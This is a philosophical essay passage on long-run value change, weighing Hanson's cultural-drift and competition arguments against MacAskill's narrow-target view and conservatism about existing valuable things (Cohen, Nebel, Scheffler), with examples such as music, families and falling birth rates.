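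Some values never had a function. Hanson calls them spandrels, after the spaces builders unintentionally leave between arches, and he told Grace that these are the values people might reasonably worry about. She suggested enjoyment and consciousness. He replied that there isn't much to say about consciousness, since nobody will ever see physical proof of it, and things with complex behaviour either have it or they don't. Consciousness is safe if it comes automatically with complex behaviour, but if an unconscious worker can do the job equally well, competitors have no reason to keep it.

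Hanson guessed that people would pay at least 5% more for an assistant or a chauffeur with real experiences. Grace thought they might prefer ones without. Her suspicion has some merit, because a person may feel more comfortable giving orders at three in the morning to a chauffeur who can't mind. Buyers would also be paying for the appearance of experience, since that is all they can check. Hanson answered that the easiest way to produce the appearance might be to produce real experience, but nobody knows whether that is true.

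The reply from function does count against the most extreme futures. Hanson called the paperclip machine a cartoonish extreme because he couldn't imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour it. This is a good answer as long as many agents compete. But Yudkowsky fears the case where one system defeats all its rivals, which would leave nothing to select against its preferences. So the reply makes a dull, lawless chaos unlikely, though it gives much less reason to expect consciousness, enjoyment and the love of novelty to survive, and these matter more than markets on most people's V.

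### A near-best future as a narrow target

Yudkowsky's minds end in obvious failure. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a subtler claim, that a future could have no obvious faults and still lose most of the value it could have had. They score futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go is 1. They set the scores in between by comparing futures with gambles. For example, a future scores 0.5 if it is as good as an even chance of extinction or a future that scores 1. A "mostly-great" future scores above 0.5, and a "eutopia" scores above 0.9.

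Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They find that a good deal could still be wrong with it.

- It might be far too small. If value grows with the number of good lives, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times more than one solar system.
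- Its people might own digital minds as they now own software, when those minds have moral claims of their own. Or they might give digital minds the vote and soon find that humans control very little.
- Its people might be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only conscious experience counts, their rich lives of striving and friendship waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. If knowledge and friendship count too, a world of pure bliss loses nearly everything.
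- The first settlers might have divided up the stars badly, and no one could do it again.

The people living there might never notice any of this, since they have what they want.

Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as several factors multiplied together, which shows how much damage one flaw can do. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average score of 0.78 but a value of only 0.021. They compare such a future to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one in the top thousandth is worth about 0.48. If 0.48 counts as the best people can hope for, fewer than 2% of futures reach half of it.

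The model is only an illustration, and its result depends heavily on the range chosen for each factor. If each factor fell between 0.8 and 1 instead, the average future would be worth 0.59. The case for a narrow target therefore depends on the list of possible mistakes and on whether societies are likely to make serious ones.

MacAskill concludes that improving the future could matter more than ensuring that humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future after that is on average 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making the future ideal if humanity survives would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. He thinks improving the future is probably harder to make progress on, and regards this as the strongest argument against his view, but he also lists concrete things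 people could do about it today.

Many people will reject the scale because it implies that if the common-sense utopia scores below 0.5, it is worse than a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this isn't intuitively obvious. They add that a person could think the gamble better and still think it wrong to take, because of the risk it imposes on others. This makes the implication less uncomfortable, though I suspect most people would think the utopia better as well as safer.

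An "easygoing" liberal would say that once people are rich, free and happy, the future is about as good as it needs to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it is surprisingly hard to turn this into a precise and plausible theory of value. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, a mostly-great future has to use almost all the resources within reach for something very specific. Capping the value of the whole universe doesn't help much, because the universe is so large that one civilisation's share of its value would stay far below the cap. Moorhouse and MacAskill also assume that any two futures can be compared, and they call this assumption very substantive. Someone who thinks that some futures are neither better nor worse than others, nor equally good, may not be able to put them on a single scale.

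Their estimate of where the world would go also assumes that people will make no more serious effort to do what is best than they do today. In a companion essay, they ask whether people might come to agree on the right values, or achieve most of what is best through trade and compromise. MacAskill thinks the two essays together support a low estimate.

The endpoint view's biggest limitation is that it compares B with A, the world people have now, while Moorhouse and MacAskill compare B with the best world people could have. A future could achieve only 5% of the value of the best one and still be a vast improvement on the present. They acknowledge that a future can be wonderful in absolute terms and still fall far short of the best. Their argument supports guiding change rather than preventing it, since freezing present values to avoid a mistake might lose most of the possible value. MacAskill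 would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state with little risk of catastrophe, many moral views and many options still open, from which society could work out where to go.

### When other people's values become a danger

If a small error in values is enough to ruin the future, humans might make that error as well as AIs. Carlsmith therefore asks how different human beings are from one another. Yudkowsky treats endless repetition of one perfect experience, or happiness inside an experience machine, as the loss of all value. Some of Carlsmith's friends favour both. If they still did after careful reflection, they would be roughly equivalent to the paperclip machine in Yudkowsky's view.

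People agree about most everyday cases, but that may be because everyday cases are easy. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city but end on opposite sides of it. Utilitarians and religious believers both favour giving to charity. Alexander suggests that following one theory to its limit would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while following the other would mean having everybody sing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. Even similar theories can lead to very different outcomes. A classical utilitarian wants as much bliss as possible, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering, would be content with an empty universe.

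Carlsmith takes this argument to its conclusion. If everyone else's values are slightly wrong, the future is safe only with oneself in charge. But people change when they read a book, fall in love or get indigestion, so one's future self is a risk too, and only one's present self can be trusted. Carlsmith says that neither he nor Yudkowsky holds this view, but that the abstract argument leads toward it unless something else is added.

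Several further assumptions would stop the slide. People might converge on similar values after enough reflection, although Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that no one has yet defended. Satisfying their selfish wants might take fairly few resources, leaving most for aims they share. Or no one might ever get the power to rearrange the galaxies to suit a single set of goals. No human has ever had that power, and Carlsmith thinks people should be wary of judging one another by what they would do with it.

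He does expect that a great many humans, even with that much power, would produce something far better than paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values between people don't lead to disaster even under extreme optimisation, and understanding why might also show us which differences between people and AIs are worth fearing.

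## The view that existing things have a claim to be kept

If the crews' new art is better than music and the change hurt nobody, the endpoint view gives no reason to regret the loss of music. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argued that people who still regret such a loss need not be mistaken. Cohen, who remained a Marxist, was defending a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, rather than a party programme.

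Most of Cohen's paper is about the idea that people can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not just for how much value it has. They can also value a thing because of its relation to them, as Cohen valued his favourite pencil eraser, which he did not think especially valuable. Finally, he thought that people should accept some things as given, and he called the wish to master everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, mentions Cohen's example of a man who slowly replaces his flesh with artificial parts.

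### A fine statue and a slightly better one

*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) quotes a passage in which Cohen imagines someone who owns a fine statue and could have a somewhat better one, but only by destroying the first. Cohen thinks that an owner who happily agrees has mistreated the old statue, because he has treated it as a container for beauty, to be thrown out when a fuller one comes along.

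Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's paper, puts the idea as an inequality. Let x be the value of the existing thing and y the value of its replacement. People should make the swap only if

y − x > Δ(x)

where Δ(x) is the extra weight that the old thing has because it is already there. Say the old statue is worth 50, the new one 55, and Δ is 10. On the endpoint view the swap gains 5 and the owner should make it. On Cohen's view 5 is less than 10, so he should keep what he has, though he should accept a new statue worth 62.

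Cohen's extra term makes the order of events matter in a way it does not in the endpoint formula. If costs are zero, the endpoint formula implies that whenever going from A to B is a loss, going from B to A is a gain. With the extra term, both swaps can be wrong. The owner of the statue worth 50 should keep it, and so should the owner of the one worth 55.

Cohen admitted that people with this bias will sometimes accept less value overall to keep a particular valuable thing. He did not say how much value they should give up. The blogger Harry noted in *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007) that Cohen, in a draft of the paper, told readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others that conflict with it. So Δ has no agreed size, and two people who accept Cohen's view could disagree about almost every actual case.

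### Slavery and the pyramids

The end of slavery destroyed institutions that had lasted for thousands of years. Cohen argues that they had no claim to be kept, because the bias applies only to things that have value, and an injustice has none. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, points out that many situations contain both good and bad, and cites Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. Nebel thinks that injustice and harm usually matter more than keeping valuable things. People may therefore do what they ought to do and still have reason to regret the valuable things lost as a result.

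The exemption is only as reliable as people's judgement of what is unjust. Many slaveholders thought slavery was fine, and the crews may think families were unjust because some children got much better parents than others. Cohen himself was a "luck egalitarian", meaning he thought it unfair for people to be worse off than others through bad luck. McPherson argues in *Existential Conservatism* that this position conflicts with Cohen's conservatism. The tension arises because people's talents and starting points in life are a large part of what they are given.

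Bader raises a more technical difficulty. If an existing good thing counts for more because it exists, an existing bad thing might count as worse for the same reason. Suppose an evil scores −10 but counts as −15 because it already exists. Replacing it with a new evil that scores −13 then looks like an improvement. Once the new evil exists, it counts as −18, so people should replace it with one that scores −16, and so on, with each replacement worse than the last. Cohen can avoid this by giving existing evils no extra weight, but Bader complains that Cohen never explains why goods and evils should be treated differently. The best explanation may be that people owe something to valuable things but not to evils. That fits Bader's suggestion to treat the claim as respect for the old thing instead of as points added to its score.

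### Whether preferring the present can be rational

In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Americans were furious, mainly because they could no longer get the old one. Nebel begins his 2015 paper with this story as an example of status quo bias. He uses the term without assuming that the preference for the status quo is stronger than the merits warrant, because that is the question he wants to answer.

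Nebel first considers subjective theories of rationality, which are influential in economics. According to these theories, nothing about an object makes it right or wrong to want it, and a person has reason to prefer something only because of what else they want. A preference can still be irrational if it rests on ignorance or is arbitrary, but Nebel argues that neither fault explains what is wrong with preferring the status quo.

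Ignorance explains some cases of status quo bias, such as when someone stays in a poor job because they don't know what other jobs would be like. But experimenters have also found the bias when people seem to know as much about the alternatives as about the current option. A theorist could stipulate that an ideal chooser must not know which option is current, but Nebel replies that this assumes the bias is irrational instead of showing it.

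To test the charge of arbitrariness, Nebel borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man who wants to avoid pain on every day except future Tuesdays. This seems mad, perhaps because Tuesday is an odd place to draw a line. But "now" is no odder a place to draw one than "I", and few people think it irrational to care specially about oneself. Nebel also imagines a woman whose greatest aim in life is to count negatively charged particles. Her aim still seems arbitrary, even though it follows a real division in nature. He concludes that these preferences lack a reason that comes from the things preferred. Subjective theories don't allow for such reasons.

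Sometimes the status quo has no claim to be kept. Suppose a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, at no cost and with no confusion. Few people would think Parliament had any reason to refuse, because driving on the left isn't valuable for its own sake. But when Satan kills Job's children and God gives him ten more, nobody thinks that Job is as well off as before with respect to his family. Nebel argues that if valuable things deserve loyalty, as Cohen claims, it is sometimes fully rational to prefer what already exists. That would help many such preferences pass the reversal test, in which we ask whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) contains the more modest proposal that a thing's own qualities directly warrant keeping it, without any bias towards the present.

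This limits what an economist can say against people who want to keep human music. If he takes their wants as given, he can tell them what their attachment would make them give up, as Hanson did when he told Callard that it would leave everyone with less of everything else. But he can't call the attachment irrational without a theory of what is worth wanting, and then he has to argue with Cohen. Nebel, however, warns that people may give Cohen's principle too much weight and use it to rationalise preferences they hold for other reasons.

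### Why an old thing should outrank a new one

Cohen's statue shows that it can be wrong to care only about the amount of value in the world. It doesn't follow that existing things should take priority. Quigley recounts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's example of Jill, an imaginary painter who values particular things without being a conservative. Jill cares about painting new pictures. She has no interest in maximising the amount of beauty in the world, and no particular interest in preserving art. She might even destroy one of her own paintings to make room for a worse one.

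Nebel's 2021 paper raises more problems for Cohen's version, which Nebel calls existential conservatism because it bases a valuable thing's claim to be kept on the fact that it exists. Nobody has reason to make a sandcastle last for ever, and nobody should cling to a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one is available. Suppose also that All Souls, Cohen's old Oxford college, became a Christian rock label that still had some value. Cohen would surely favour reversing the change the next day if someone could, but his principle would protect the label.

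Quigley also describes a thought experiment by the philosopher O'Brien that tests whether destruction is bad in itself. It compares two histories of the universe. In one, a valuable thing has always existed and is then destroyed. In the other, the same thing comes into being at that moment and lasts for ever. Someone with no personal stake who prefers the second history must think that destruction is bad apart from its effect on how long the thing exists. Quigley accepts that some people have this preference but doubts that anything so abstract explains how strongly people feel about losing what they know. The preference does seem faint next to Job's grief.

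Scheffler bases the claim on people's attitudes, so Nebel calls his view attitudinal conservatism. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler holds that a disposition to preserve things is part of valuing them. Valuing something involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and nobody is acquainted with a thing that has never existed. This account handles sandcastles and record labels fairly well. But Nebel thinks it would be wrong to let opera disappear if he could easily prevent it, even though he doesn't value opera. He also thinks there is reason to preserve planets that nobody has ever seen.

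He therefore proposes object-affecting conservatism. On this view, some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and people should want them to fare well. Most of these things fare badly if they are destroyed, so there is a reason to keep them for their own sake. There is no reason of the same kind to create a replacement if, as many philosophers think, nothing can be better off for having come into existence. The view gives no such reason to keep the Nazi Party, because although it could fare well or badly, it isn't worth caring about.

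This is a convincing account of why it is wrong to replace people, but it is much harder to accept for statues. Nebel thinks that grinding up a sculpture is bad for the sculpture and that ending a friendship is bad for the friendship, but he allows that others may think fewer kinds of things can fare well or badly. If only people and animals can, his principle leaves out most of what Cohen wanted to save.

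Quigley thinks people want to keep things for a more ordinary reason. They put time and attention into the things around them, become familiar with them, and suffer when they lose them. This explains why they want to restore what they have just lost, and why that wish gradually fades. Quigley argues that Nebel's account explains this pattern less well, because a newly made replacement would also be worth caring about, and the harm to the original has already happened.

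Attachment can also be a reason to choose something that has never existed. If someone has spent years designing a dream house, it would be better to build them that house than a very different one that is slightly more valuable. Similarly, someone who has spent decades imagining a civilisation spread across the galaxies may be attached to that future and would feel its loss.

A reformer could answer that if breaking attachments hurts, people should form fewer of them. Quigley replies with Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone always ready to trade in a spouse for a slightly better one would probably have a worse life than someone content with their marriage, and much of the benefit comes from not making the comparison. This defence is plausible, but it makes existing things' claim to be kept depend on people's welfare, and Quigley thinks it is compatible with a sophisticated way of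 maximising value. In the endpoint formula, the pain of broken attachments belongs in C.

Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows how someone who holds the endpoint view could account for the rest. Things can have final value because of their history. For example, the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation may be worth more than an identical pen. If so, V(A) already includes the value of a thing's past. Perhaps people are right to keep old things simply because they are better, in which case the formula needs no extra term.

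Sass raises this reply in order to answer it. He imagines a town that can keep its cathedral or replace it with a theme park, and thinks it should keep the cathedral. He then imagines that the town has no cathedral and can build either the theme park or a cathedral very similar to the one in the first case. Permits would delay the park for so long that a cathedral built instead would by then have the same historical importance as the original. In this second case, he thinks it might be right to choose the park. He illustrates the pattern with invented strengths for each reason: 98 for keeping the less valuable thing, 90 for creating it, and 95 for creating the more valuable alternative.

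If that is right, the history counted in V(A) can't be the full explanation, because both cathedrals end up with the same history. Sass's explanation is that demolishing the old one shows disrespect for an existing heritage, whereas nobody can disrespect a heritage that doesn't exist yet. The case is too contrived to settle much, because people who prefer the park to the new cathedral may have failed to imagine the centuries of history the new cathedral would acquire. His example of tearing down a war memorial to build the park is more persuasive, since many people who would never have campaigned for the memorial would object to its demolition.

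### Five hundred years on

Everyone now alive will be dead by the time of the crews, even if people soon start living to 180, and most of the objects they own will be gone too. Cohen's view gives a strong reason not to let anyone kill and replace existing people, but much less guidance about who should come after them.

Bader explains why with a case in which x will disappear whatever anyone does, and people can choose only whether y or z replaces it. Neither y nor z has a claim, because it is still undecided which of them will exist. The bias can protect only the fact that something replaces x. Generations succeed one another in the same way, so as far as individual people are concerned, Cohen's view gives no reason to prefer familiar descendants to strange ones.

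The view is useful here only if it protects longer-lived things. Nebel counts practices, traditions, cultures such as the Byzantine, and institutions such as Oxford University among the things that deserve preservation. He also discusses kinds of experience. If people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, he thinks the loss would be regrettable in itself, even if they felt better overall. Music and kinship could have the same kind of claim.

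But practices last by changing, so it is hard to say when one has ended. If the practice is "the songs that parents sing today", it will normally vanish within a few generations, and people would have to resist ordinary changes to save it. If it is "art", the crews still have it. Callard noticed this problem in Hanson's calm about laughter, because Hanson can describe a practice so broadly that it always survives. A conservative can instead describe it so narrowly that it is always dying, and Cohen's principle doesn't determine how broad the description should be.

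Even if everyone agreed on the description, the claim would probably not outlast the people who sing. The table applies each account to music.

| Account | While people still sing | When nobody alive has ever sung |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen: valuable things that exist | Music has a claim | The crews' own art has the claim |
| Scheffler: valuable things that people value | Music has a claim on those who value it | It has none, unless someone comes to value it again |
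| Nebel: things worth caring about that can fare well or badly | It has a claim if a practice can fare well or badly | It might still be good for music to resume |
| Quigley: things people would suffer from losing | Music has a claim | It has none, unless someone grows attached to the recordings |
| Sass: things that connect people with a heritage | Music has a claim | The recordings may have a claim, but it is less clear that anyone must sing |

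Most of these accounts therefore give people a reason to resist the loss of music while it is happening, but little reason to condemn it afterwards. Quigley's account may not even give them a reason to resist if the change is slow enough, because when each generation sings slightly less than the one before, nobody loses anything they were deeply attached to.

Cohen accepted that future things can deserve the same respect as present ones. So on his view, our descendants will have a reason to keep whatever they have, even if they have it because of a mistake, and people now can't dictate what they must keep. In the earlier example, the statue is worth 50 and Δ is 10 for every statue, so the owner should refuse a replacement worth 55 and accept one worth 62. If he wrongly accepts the one worth 55, Bader's argument implies that he should then keep it, because replacing it with the one worth 62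 would gain only 7, which is less than Δ. Similarly, if the crews' world came about through a foolish decision, and bringing back families would be only a modest improvement, the crews should leave things as they are.

The principle also favours large leaps over small steps. If every new model improves on the last by 5 and requires destroying the whole, a conservative with a Δ of 10 will refuse every step but would accept a single leap of 15. Aaronson, by contrast, preferred gradual change to abrupt replacement. A defender of Cohen can reply that a small change to a practice seldom destroys it, so Δ should be small too. That is probably right for music, but it helps less with all-or-nothing choices, such as whether children grow up in families or in crews.

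### Attachment as the reason people care about the future

Hanson thinks that attachment to the present turns people against the future, but Scheffler thinks this attachment is the main reason they care about the future. Scheffler first presented his argument in lectures at Oxford in 2015.

Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already value. Meijers and Wolters (2020) list his four kinds of reason for caring about future generations in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*

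- People have an interest in there being future generations, since medical research and many other activities would lose much of their point without them.
- They love humanity, and its end would grieve them even apart from their own unfinished projects.
- They value songs, friendships and traditions, all of which would end with it.
- There is a kind of reciprocity, because future people depend on present ones for their living conditions, and present people depend on future ones for much of the meaning of what they do.

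All four depend on attachments to things that exist or have existed. People can't be attached to an unwritten novel the way they are to one they have read. But valuing something partly means wanting it to last, so people who love novels want others to keep reading and writing them long after their own deaths. Scheffler concludes that this sort of conservatism supports concern for future generations instead of competing with it.

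If he is right, the fear-of-change argument has a drawback that Hanson didn't consider. People who shed their attachment to present ways of life would no longer dread the crews, but they might not care whether civilisation reached the stars or died out next century, which matters a great deal to Hanson. Callard made a similar point to Hanson when she said that particular attachments drive people to innovate.

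Scheffler's view allows for change. Human beings have always invented new ways of living, so wanting humanity to continue includes wanting it to keep inventing them. It is less clear how strange humanity's successors could become. Crocker (2021) quotes Scheffler as saying that what matters to people is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue", and argues that Scheffler's reasons would still apply if later generations came about in very unfamiliar ways. That would let people care about strange successors for the sake of what those successors carried on, but it gives less support for caring about successors who carried on nothing.

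The philosopher Hilary Greaves makes the most serious objection in her review of *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, where she says that Scheffler mostly describes how people do care about the future, when the question was why they should. Asking "why love humanity?" or why anyone should want beautiful singing to continue is not very different from asking why anyone should worry about future generations. Hanson could accept Scheffler's whole account of people's motives and say that it describes the partiality he objects to. Meijers and Wolters share Greaves's worry about love of humanity, and doubt that anyone can justify it without appealing to morality.

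Greaves also gives another explanation of why the future matters, one that doesn't depend on attachment to anything in the present. On a broadly utilitarian view, everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live. If there will be 10^16 future people, which she calls a fairly conservative estimate, lowering the welfare of all of them by 0.00001% would be about as bad as losing a billion lives (10^16 × 10^−7). On this view, the crews' contentment counts in full, and their indifference to music is bad only if it makes their lives worse. Meijers and Wolters compare Scheffler's reasons to the non-moral reasons that rich countries might have to end global poverty. Such reasons may be real, but they are trivial compared with the badness of poverty itself.

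Scheffler answers the charge of bias by arguing that no one can be attached to things neutrally. A person can't love the friends they haven't met as they love the friends they have, so they could stop favouring existing things only by giving up attachment. This is a good defence of attachment, but Greaves's view doesn't require anyone to give it up, because people can love their friends and still believe that the happiness of strangers matters just as much. Scheffler accepts that some reasons to care about the future don't depend on attachment, but he thinks they are weaker than those that do. If he is right, the end of singing could count heavily against a world full of contented people, whereas it would hardly count at all if Greaves is right about how strong those reasons are.

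## The view that what matters is how values come to change

The crews' world could have come about in very different ways. Perhaps thousands of communities raised children in their own way for several centuries, and those with crews prospered and were copied until few families were left. Or perhaps the whole world already shared one culture, a handful of admired writers made families seem embarrassing, and nearly everyone agreed within two generations. Both histories end with the same contented people and the same forgotten music, so on the endpoint view they differ only in the harm done along the way. On the process view, we have some reason to trust the result if it came from centuries of competition, but hardly any if it came from a fashion among writers.

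People who take this view disagree about which processes to trust. Hanson now trusts competition between whole cultures. Some of his critics prefer argument, and others want people to choose their future deliberately, which competition tends to prevent.

### Why a norm is harder to test than a tool

Hanson set out his version in late 2024 or early 2025, in the post that separates tools from norms. He wrote there that he had been worrying about cultural drift for a year, and *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk he gave about it in 2024.

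He starts by partly defending the fear of change. He argues that for most of history, people lived by a large stock of inherited habits, which changed mainly when people made mistakes or forgot things. These changes usually did harm, so people evolved to be wary of change in general. They also evolved to be eager for rare improvements, which they found by experimenting and by copying habits that were popular, that high-status people had, or that visibly worked, such as using a new fishing net that caught more fish.

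The village can't use the same method to learn whether young people should choose whom they marry. A couple who defy the custom find out what their neighbours think of them, but not what would happen if everybody did the same. The real test of a shared norm is whether the communities that live by it grow or die, which takes generations to see.

Hanson accepts that some testing of this kind has happened in recent centuries, as less successful cultures copied more successful ones. But he thinks activists within cultures started much of the change. Activists also compete, but the winners are those who persuade the most people, and he finds it hard to see why that should favour norms that sustain a culture for centuries. He allows that earlier evolution might have given people a knack for backing the right activists, though nobody has found one. Without such a knack, he argues, cultures have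 been getting worse at sustaining themselves for two or three hundred years.

One reader objected that nobody tests tools properly either, since a new technology such as the contraceptive pill can reach almost everyone before its slow effects appear. Hanson conceded much of this, but answered that people test tools well enough for local, short-term effects. He said the other effects have so far been small enough on average to neglect, with no guarantee that this will continue. The difference he draws between tools and norms is therefore one of degree. The pill also changed norms, which shows how hard it would be to keep inventing tools while holding norms still.

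### Variety, selection pressure and drift

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that followed the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* in late 2025 or 2026, quotes Hanson on what cultural evolution needs. Cultures have to differ (variety), or there is nothing to select. The differences have to affect which cultures grow and which disappear (selection pressure). Both have to be strong enough to outweigh changes inside cultures for reasons unrelated to success (drift), as well as changes in the world around them.

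An invented example shows how these work together. Half the world's people live in cultures that score 60 for how well their norms sustain them, and half in cultures that score 40. A culture grows by 20% in a century for every ten points it scores above 50, and shrinks by 20% for every ten points below. After a century, these changes in size raise the average person's culture score from 50 to (60 × 1.2 + 40 × 0.8) ÷ 2 = 52. Over the same century, drift lowers every culture's score by one point.

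| Situation | Gain from selection | Loss from drift | Net change in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Cultures grow alike (52 and 48) | 0.08 | 1 | −0.92 |
| Life gets safer (2% growth per ten points, not 20%) | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Drift triples | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| All three at once | 0.008 | 3 | −2.99 |

When the differences between cultures shrink to a fifth of their size, the gain from selection shrinks to a twenty-fifth, because the better cultures are then both only slightly better and growing only slightly faster than the rest.

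Hanson thinks the modern world is in the bottom row. By his account, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, which are now merging into a single culture led by a world elite. Cultures now rarely die, because people are healthy, rich and at peace. Activists, who push for large changes, have become heroes. Meanwhile, the economy has repeatedly doubled in less than twenty years, so norms have had more to adapt to than ever.

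The example assumes that drift always does harm. Hanson's reason is that random changes to a working system usually damage it, but activists don't choose their causes at random. If they are right more often than they are wrong, drift does less harm and may even do more good than harm. Some of his readers also doubt that activists lead, and think they mostly express what people have already begun to believe.

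### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main example is the fall in births. A culture whose members don't replace themselves cannot last, however happy they are. If women have 1.4 children on average and 2.1 are needed, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, and after five generations (about 150 years) 13% of the population is left. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports that Hanson expects innovation to stop in 50 to 100 years and civilisation to decline much as Rome did. Over the following centuries, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would repopulate the world.

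The step from fewer people to no innovation is the weakest. Hanson relies on economic models in which new ideas come from people, so a shrinking population produces fewer ideas. He cites a paper by the economist Charles Jones, but Jones wrote that his results were not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think modern research depends less on population size than on institutions such as formal education. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap enough human-level AI would keep the economy growing and innovating, but doubts it will come in time. That doubt already looks hard to defend, though AI workers would not by themselves bring back selection between human cultures.

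It is also uncertain how far falling births are a case of drift. Births have fallen in countries with very different traditions. A single world culture adopting a bad norm would explain this, but so could contraception, schooling and city life, which could have had the same effect in cultures that never copied each other. Many Haredim live in modern cities and still have large families, so norms evidently matter, which is some evidence for Hanson. But this doesn't show that activists, rather than wealth and technology, changed everyone else's norms.

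If the Amish do inherit the earth, selection between cultures will have worked, though slowly. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes an embarrassed first thought that this doesn't sound so bad, at least compared with extinction. It answers that anyone who values modern civilisation's open-mindedness, respect for personal autonomy or norm against hitting children has an interest in preserving that civilisation. This is a good answer, but it appeals to what the values are, not to how they arose. Someone who judged cultures purely by whether they last would have no reason to prefer modern civilisation to the Amish.

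Remedies are hard to find. Governments could subsidise unusual communities, but the children would join the majority unless the communities were very insular, and people hate cults too much to subsidise insular ones. States could try to steer their own cultures towards whatever lasts, but earlier attempts were called Social Darwinism, and few people want to repeat them. Hanson (2026) doesn't want to bring back the old drivers of adaptation, mass death and fragmentation, but writes that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find other ways to adapt.

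### Whether Hanson has changed his mind

In 2023 Hanson told people that their fear of strange descendants was a poor guide, but less than two years later he told them to be very afraid of cultural drift. His standard is the same in both cases. In Lantz's version of the talk with Grace, Hanson says that successful cultures survive and spread by persisting, growing and being copied, and that his most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. Descendants meet this standard by flourishing and multiplying, however strange or familiar they are.

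He also told Mowshowitz, again in Lantz's words, that competition had driven change through most of history, and asked whether people dared to throttle that engine. He later argued that people have already done so unintentionally, by merging their cultures and by ending most of the famines and wars that used to destroy weak cultures. He could therefore say that he has been defending competition as the driver of change all along.

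But he has changed his view of the facts. In 2023 he called the success of some cultures over others the major force behind changing values, and he thought even if the economy doubled every year, its dominant actors would still be adapting. He now thinks activists caused much of the value change of the last few centuries and that hardly anything has tested it. The change of mind seems to have been painful, since *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying he feels betrayed by a culture he still loves.

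The new account weakens part of the old argument. If much of what we now call progress was drift, some of the past generations that Hanson imagined voting against it may have been right. Nobody can tell yet, because according to Hanson the harm from bad norms takes a long time to appear.

He remains more hopeful about AI. He told Mowshowitz that a larger economy with artificial minds in it would have more kinds of agents and more variety, which is one of the things he now thinks human cultures lack. But it is doubtful that AIs would add this variety. Aaronson pointed out to him that today's systems learn from humanity's collective output, so they might turn out to be another branch of the world culture that worries him.

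### Whether argument can replace selection

Ideas also compete inside people's heads. A reader of Hanson's essay argued that people keep or drop a value according to how well it fits with everything else they think. Someone who wants everyone to be healthy and also supports a certain economic system will feel pressure to reconsider if they learn that the system makes people ill. On this account, values are tested whenever someone thinks about them, without anyone having to die. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* makes a similar case on a larger scale, arguing that humans could use selection in thought and culture to anticipate the more destructive selection in the world.

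Hanson answered that coherence is of limited use in choosing values. He is probably right if the question is which values will survive, because consistent values can still die out. Arguments against slavery showed many people that owning human beings conflicted with their other beliefs. Another argument might persuade people that all children deserve an equal start, that families make this impossible, and that crews should therefore replace them. Each step could be sound and the resulting values consistent, but the crews might still die out because nobody in them wanted to have babies.

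However, slave societies passed the test of survival for thousands of years. To judge whether a change was justified, and not just whether it will last, we need the test that Hanson thinks is weak. The process view is more plausible if it requires a change to pass both tests.

### When what survives is bad

The spread of farming is the standard example of a change that selection favoured and that may have made life worse. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Yet Assadi recounts in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Farming was a great success by Hanson's standard, but a hunter-gatherer who cared about his grandchildren's health might have thought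 it a change for the worse.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the same could happen again, though he doesn't predict that it will. He wants to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution left to itself leads somewhere good. If it leads somewhere bad, he thinks people could avoid long-term disaster only by taking control of their own evolution.

Hanson argues, as a partial defence, that competition produces more variety than people expect. He told Mowshowitz, in Lantz's paraphrase, that someone reasoning from first principles might have predicted that a single best organism for turning sunlight into food would crowd out all the others, but the actual biosphere is full of different organisms. Biologists have an explanation that fits his point. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in eating it, infecting it or avoiding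 it, so its advantage shrinks. Mowshowitz replied that variety falls sharply wherever humans apply a lot of pressure of their own, as on farmland.

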